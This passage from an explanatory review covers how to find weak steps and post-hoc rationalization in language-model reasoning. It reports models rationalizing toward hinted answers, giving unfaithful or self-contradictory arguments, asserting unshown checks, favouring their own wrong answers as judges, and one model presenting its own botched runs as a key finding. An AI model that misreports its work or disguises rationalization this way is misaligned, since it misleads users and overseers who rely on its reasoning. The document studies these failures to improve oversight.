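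Together, these results suggest that post-hoc reasoning is a greater concern for the caretaker in the concert problem than in the paint problem. A model is unlikely to have an answer for the number of tins before it does the arithmetic. But "Can the concert go ahead?" has only two answers, and a model could easily be biased toward one of them as soon as it reads the question.

### Reasoning with an answer in view

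The risk is even greater if an answer is already in the conversation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, looking for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In one version the hint was an expert's opinion, and in another it was a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. The models switched most often when the prompt presented the hinted answer as the model's own earlier reply and then asked it to explain its reasoning.

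This last version resembles a natural way to use the reasoning-only prompt. The caretaker asks whether the concert can go ahead, gets a yes, and then asks for the reasoning without the conclusion. By then the conclusion is already in the conversation, even if the model doesn't repeat it. It is safer to ask for the reasoning first or in a new conversation.

Reading the reasoning may not reveal the hint's influence. For responses that didn't mention the hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes on the activations before any reasoning predicted which answers would switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning. A larger model might have predicted the switches better from the text. The hinted option was easy to recover from the activations at the start of the reasoning, but recovery fell close to chance in the middle and improved again near the end. The hint could therefore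 affect the answer without staying recoverable throughout the reasoning.

Telling the model to keep the answer to itself doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking questions along with finished answers and had it write the reasoning in between, which is a way of producing training data. Some prompts added, "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end". To measure how much the answer steered the writing, they calculated how much easier each next token was to predict for a model that could see the answer:

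dependence = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the answer has no influence on the text, seeing the answer doesn't help predict the text, and the dependence is zero. Two other measures are how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning and how much the reasoning revealed about the answer. The table shows all three, with higher values meaning more dependence on the answer.

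| Instruction | Answer's words in the reasoning | Dependence while writing | Reasoning gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning but made the reasoning depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. A simpler possible explanation is that the words the model avoids depend on the answer, so seeing the answer makes the text easier to predict. Either way, reasoning that doesn't mention the answer is poor evidence that the answer didn't influence it.

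The outline worked better. The model first listed the steps with labels such as "plan" or "inference", and described each step's purpose but not its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then wrote the full reasoning from this list. For the concert, such an outline might read "find the limit, find its conditions, count the people, compare", and a reader would notice if the conditions never appeared in the full reasoning. Peng and colleagues didn't test outlines for this purpose, and their model could see the answer while it wrote the outlines.

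### Post-hoc reasoning without a hint

Models also argue toward an answer when nobody has suggested one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", to 15 leading models of the time. Each model answered every question ten times, in separate conversations. A model that consistently answers "no" to both questions contradicts itself, even if each argument looks reasonable alone.

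Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it dropped this argument and again answered no, saying that the two places were too far apart for "south" to mean anything.

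Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory only if the two answers differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

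Most of the contradictory pairs involved changed facts, such as different release dates for the same film. A reader who saw only one response would have to look up the date to know whether it was right. In the typical model, 45% of the contradictory pairs involved a switch of argument, sometimes along with changed facts. The reasoning-only prompt has a better chance of exposing these switches. If Gemini's second response had stopped after placing the salt flat in Argentina and the river in India, most readers would have concluded that the salt flat is further south.

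Some models also contradicted themselves because they answered when they didn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when it had a small reasoning budget. With a much larger budget, it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no, and it contradicted itself slightly more often. Allowing the reply "N/A" reduced the contradictions a little in most models.

Even a correct answer can rest on an unsupported step. In a separate test on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which an equation has a solution. It showed that n = 1 works, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, and then ruled out all larger values "after careful examination". The answer was right, but the solution included no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.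 A reader who accepts each step as stated will miss this kind of gap even if the conclusion is left out, because the unsupported claim is one of the steps.

### An untested remedy

None of these studies tested the reasoning-only prompt as a remedy for post-hoc reasoning. Peng and colleagues came closest, but they gave the model the answer and let it state that answer at the end. A model that has to find its own answer may respond differently when told to leave it out.

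Researchers could use the reversed questions to test whether leaving out the conclusion reduces post-hoc reasoning. A model would write reasoning without a conclusion for both versions of each question, and a fresh reader would finish the arguments. If post-hoc reasoning is reduced, the steps should lead to contradictory answers less often than the model's ordinary responses do. Leaving out the conclusion may not help, because the model still sees the question, and in the experiments by Cox and colleagues the question was often sufficient to predict the answer.

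Hiding the question is a stronger precaution than hiding the conclusion. In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the model that wrote each inference never saw the question. The caretaker could do something similar by first asking, "How many people does this certificate allow in the hall, and on what conditions?" and mentioning the concert only afterwards. The model could still misread the certificate, but not knowing about the concert should make it less likely to leave out the exits.

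## Do other checks find weak steps better than the model's own account?

A model seems to have no special advantage in finding errors in its own argument, and in several experiments other readers did better. Other checks help most when they add something the model lacked when it wrote the argument, such as fresh attempts at the problem, training on labelled mistakes, or a program that tests whether a conclusion follows. Most take more work than asking the model one question, and some miss the errors that the model makes every time.

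### Whether the writer is a good reader of its own work

Barak and colleagues proposed comparing a model's reports on its own work with its reports on another model's. A related test by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "The answer is 3". In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui then calculates a blind spot:

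blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On primary-school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 33%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The table gives their average accuracy.

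| Type of problem | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Primary-school maths | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder maths, with errors from real solutions | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The last column shows that adding the word "Wait" after the error recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models could already correct many of these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training data. In common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models can contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

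The two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. An error in the user's message calls for a response, but nothing prompts a model to look back in the middle of its own reply. The weakest-step question does, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the model's difficulty in finding its own errors when asked that question.

Tsui also tested mistakes that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message instead, the models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases, though they may have noticed more errors than they fixed. A user who pastes a small model's reasoning into a new conversation as someone else's work can therefore expect only a modest benefit. Whatever caused the mistake usually seems to affect the model's second reading too.

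Giving the work to a different model avoids some of this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 open models judge whole answers from themselves, from models in the same family and from other families. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a user kept only the answers the checker accepted:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

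Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73%, a gain of 13 percentage points over the original 60%. Models gained the least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by other models in the same family, and the most from checks by models in a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

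Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while working. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The pattern may also arise because models from other families are often weaker than a strong model, so their mistakes may be easier to spot.

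*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations better. Six models judged answers to questions about medical images, and the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that would accept half of comparable wrong answers from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

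Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

Recent models can also misinterpret their own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A model that reports its own mistake as a finding is unlikely to name it as the weakest step.

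So it makes sense to ask a model from another company which step is weakest as well. But different models can share a weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* gave models the same flawed reasoning that its human readers had seen, and omissions were again the hardest errors for every model to detect. A missing premise leaves nothing in the text to point at, unlike a contradiction or an invented fact.

### Comparing a solution with other attempts

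If a model solves the paint problem 20 times, most of the attempts will probably contain the figure 106 m², and the one with 116 m² will stand out. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* turns this idea into a method that needs only the written solutions:

1. The model solves the problem 20 times. It writes each step as an operation and a result, and lists the earlier steps that the new one depends on.
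2. A program uses an answer key to pick out the solutions that reached the right answer.
3. The program compares each step of the solution under review with the steps of those right solutions.
4. Steps that match get a high score, and steps that depart from the shared pattern get a low one.

In the simple version, the score of step t is its similarity to the steps t′ in each right solution S, averaged over all the right solutions:

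score(t) = average over S of [highest similarity between t and any t′ in S]

Some variants use the mean similarity within each solution instead of the highest. A small language model can judge similarity by whether one step implies the other, so different wording doesn't count as disagreement.

The graph version also accounts for how steps depend on one another. It treats each solution as a network and finds the largest part it shares with each correct solution. A step's target score is the share of correct solutions for which the step falls within this common part. The researchers trained a small neural network on 2,000 solutions to predict these scores, so it could score a new solution without repeating the comparisons. On the primary-school problems, this cut the scoring time from 19 hours to 3 minutes with about the same accuracy.

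The table compares the graph version with asking the model whether each step is true. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "DeepSeek" means the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and "Phi-4" means the reasoning version.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, asked | Llama 3.1 8B, graph | DeepSeek, asked | DeepSeek, graph | Phi-4, asked | Phi-4, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
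| Questions that combine several facts | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The same questions, first wrong step only | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Competition maths | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The graph version did better in every case, though for two of the models it was not far above guessing on competition maths. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it was trained with an answer key that the questioned model never had. GPT-4o also labelled these steps as right or wrong. On GPT-4 solutions whose steps people had labelled, the best simple version scored 0.82 and the graph version 0.66, so the graph version isn't always better.

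In a smaller test, closer to the weakest-step question, the researchers took 50 wrong solutions from each of two models and checked whether the lowest-scoring step was the error a person had identified. The two matched in 30 of Phi-4's solutions and 40 of DeepSeek's. The researchers didn't ask the models to name their own weakest steps in these solutions, so the test doesn't directly compare the scores with the models' own answers.

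Low scores also helped models correct their answers. In one example, the model had to find when the publisher of a literary magazine was founded, but used the magazine's founding date instead. The method gave the model's first steps low scores. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong didn't help it find the mistake, but pointing out the low-scoring steps did. Across a set of such questions, this feedback raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5% over just telling the model it was wrong.

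Users usually have no answer key, so the researchers tried using the majority answer instead, on questions that combine several facts. Phi-4's majority solutions overlapped with the right ones about 80% of the time, and the AUROC stayed at 0.66. For Llama, the overlap was about 28%, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. If most attempts make the same mistake, it becomes part of the shared pattern, and a correct step can look unusual.

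The method can also flag a correct but unusual step. In the paint problem, a model might work out the litres for one coat and then double them. This is correct, but it never produces the 212 m² that most correct solutions would contain. Among the fifth of steps with the lowest scores, 15% to 22% were correct, depending on the model and task. This looks low partly because errors were common in these tests, where the published accuracies imply that roughly 30% to 60% of steps were wrong. In a ten-step solution with a single error, flagging the lowest fifth would mark two steps, at least one of them correct.

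Even when the method works, it can flag later steps as well as the original error. In the paint answer, the 232 m² in step 3 and the 21.1 litres in step 4 also differ from those in a correct solution, because they carry the error forward. A reader should therefore check the earliest low-scoring step first, even if a later step scores lower.

More attempts also helped with Phi-4, raising the AUROC from about 0.60 with five or ten to 0.66 with fifteen or more. A user without the software can try a rough version by asking the question a few times in separate conversations and looking for the first figure or claim where the solutions differ.

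### Starting again from each step

A related check restarts the model from different points in one solution. Wen and colleagues did this to find steps that the model tends to get wrong, and Bogdan and colleagues did it to measure how much each sentence affects the answer. To look for an error, a user would have the model continue several times after step 1, several times after step 2, and so on. In the paint problem, continuations from step 1 would mostly end at 5 tins, and continuations from step 2, which keep the 116 m², would mostly end at 6, so the user could trace the slip to step 2.

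This doesn't require an answer key, because a change in the usual answer is visible without one. But the change only shows where the solutions diverge. Someone still has to decide which answer is right, because a step that corrects an earlier mistake also changes the answer.

The amount of computation depends on how many points the user tries. Running 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence solution would take 14,400 continuations. If the answer changes only once, the user can run far fewer by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the part that contains the change. Eight positions are then enough for 144 sentences, or 80 continuations at ten per position. Reasoning that backtracks can change direction several times, in which case halving could lead to the wrong place.

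The user also needs a way to make the model continue from a partial solution. Some programming interfaces allow this. In an ordinary chat, the user can paste in the first few steps and ask the model to finish.

Restarting misses any error that the model makes every time. If the model always gets paint coverage wrong, the continuations will agree wherever they start. Restarting also misses a false step that doesn't affect the answer. For example, the slip wouldn't change the answer if the paint came in 6-litre tins.

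Resampling the whole solution may be enough for someone who needs only a reliable answer. Lu and colleagues had models try again, up to ten times, until a checker accepted the answer, and the improvement closely followed the verifier gain. Resampling can replace a bad answer without identifying the wrong step.

### Models trained to judge steps

A step verifier is a model trained on reasoning in which each step is labelled right or wrong. Labelling takes the most work, since people or a stronger model have to check the training solutions line by line. Once trained, the verifier can score a new solution in a single pass. In Mavi and colleagues' tests, a trained scorer detected flawed maths solutions far better than the model's own ratings did.

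Researchers usually test step verifiers by checking whether they can identify the first error in solutions from collections such as ProcessBench. A verifier must find the error in flawed solutions and accept correct ones. The benchmark score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. Strong general models can now do this task without special training as verifiers. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge in Theron's study, had a harmonic mean of 0.91.

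Such scores don't carry over to harder material. When Yeadon and colleagues had models check frontier models' physics solutions without a reference answer, the checkers found the exact faulty step in only about a quarter of the flawed solutions. A high benchmark score is therefore good evidence that a model can check school mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can check a frontier model's work at the edge of that model's ability.

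*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and also at checking solutions from other models. This suggests that the training improved a general skill in reading arguments, because insight into its own workings wouldn't help a model judge another model's solution.

### Programs that test whether a step follows

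A logic checker doesn't estimate how likely a step is to be right. It works out whether the step follows from stated premises. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built one into a tool called ReasonDiag, which examines reasoning in four stages:

1. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences and sets aside those that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach".
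2. For each remaining step, a language model identifies the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims. If the sources conflict or there are none, it flags the claim for the reader to examine.
4. A language model translates each step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the step follows.

A program like Z3 can check a step by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. For example, Z3 would reject a remaining area of 116 m² if the wall is 120 m² and the openings total 14 m².

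The factual and logical checks catch different errors. In one of the tool's examples, a model must calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and sets up the subtraction 2025 − 1992. That step follows from the premise, so a logic checker would not flag it. Only the search for evidence can reveal that the telescope was launched in 1990.

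Logic checking is promising for finding omissions, which both people and models often miss. In the concert problem, the certificate allows 200 people when both exits are open. A checker could find a case in which all four steps are true but the concert can't go ahead because one exit is closed. This works only if the steps are translated into logic faithfully. A language model that silently adds "both exits are open" would hide the gap, and one that leaves out a premise would make a sound step look unsupported. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models found 90% of the premises. If a step has three premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being found, the checker gets all three only 73% of the time.

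In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language for a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This rules out faulty deductions much more reliably than any reader could. The reader still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved. The checker would accept a valid proof about the paint even if the coverage figure came from the wrong tin. The method also requires a precise formal version of the problem, which a legal argument or a medical judgment seldom has.

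### What helps a human reviewer

Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they sometimes or often reviewed the reasoning. One started by checking whether the plan was reasonable, another by looking for key assumptions and results, and a third by looking for errors where the model repeated itself. Several complained that the reasoning was too long, or that they couldn't trace a conclusion back to its premises after the model corrected itself or changed direction.

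ReasonDiag therefore shows the whole chain as a diagram, marks suspected errors and links each step to the steps it depends on. A user can follow a wrong result back to its source, read the evidence behind a warning and dismiss the warning if it is mistaken. In the paint problem, such a tool would connect the 6 tins to the 116 m² through the two calculations in between, which naming the weakest step does not do.

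Interviews with 16 participants indicated that the tool helped them understand long reasoning, find wrong steps and identify root causes better than reading plain text did. This is encouraging, but interviews are weaker evidence than counting how many errors people find with and without the tool.

There seems to be no experiment on whether a step named by the model saves reviewers time or draws them away from the real error. A wrong suggestion only changes the order of checking if the reviewer still checks the other steps, but it does real damage if the reviewer confirms that the named step is sound and stops. The caretaker would make this mistake by looking up the coverage on the second coat, finding that it is right and going to buy 6 tins. Reviewers with little time are the most likely to stop early, and asking the model which step it is least sure of also appeals to them most.

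The table compares the methods. For a single everyday answer, asking a second model and repeating the question a few times are the easiest checks to add to the weakest-step question. The other methods make more sense for long or expensive work.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per answer | Evidence that it finds errors | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-step question | Any chat model | One prompt | Few direct tests; small models' own step ratings are close to guessing | Errors in steps the model considers safe |
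| Same question to another company's model | A second model | One prompt | Checks across model families gave the largest gains, but for whole answers | Missing premises and errors common to both models |
| Comparison with other attempts | An answer key or a reliable majority | About 20 solutions | The lowest-scoring step was the error in 60% and 80% of wrong solutions from two models | Errors in most attempts; it also flags unusual sound steps |
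| Restarting from each step | A way to continue partial solutions | Dozens to thousands of continuations | Fresh attempts reveal fragile steps and changes in the answer | Habitual errors and errors that don't affect the answer |
| Trained step verifier | Labelled steps for training | One reading | AUROC of 0.91 for flawed school maths solutions, against 0.55 for the model's own ratings | Many errors in harder or unfamiliar subjects |
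| Logic or proof checker | A faithful formal translation | Several model calls per step, or a full formal proof | Conclusive about whether the formal step follows | False premises and mistranslations |
| Tool for tracing errors | Software and a willing reader | The reader's time | Favourable interviews with 16 people | Errors that neither the software nor the reader notices |
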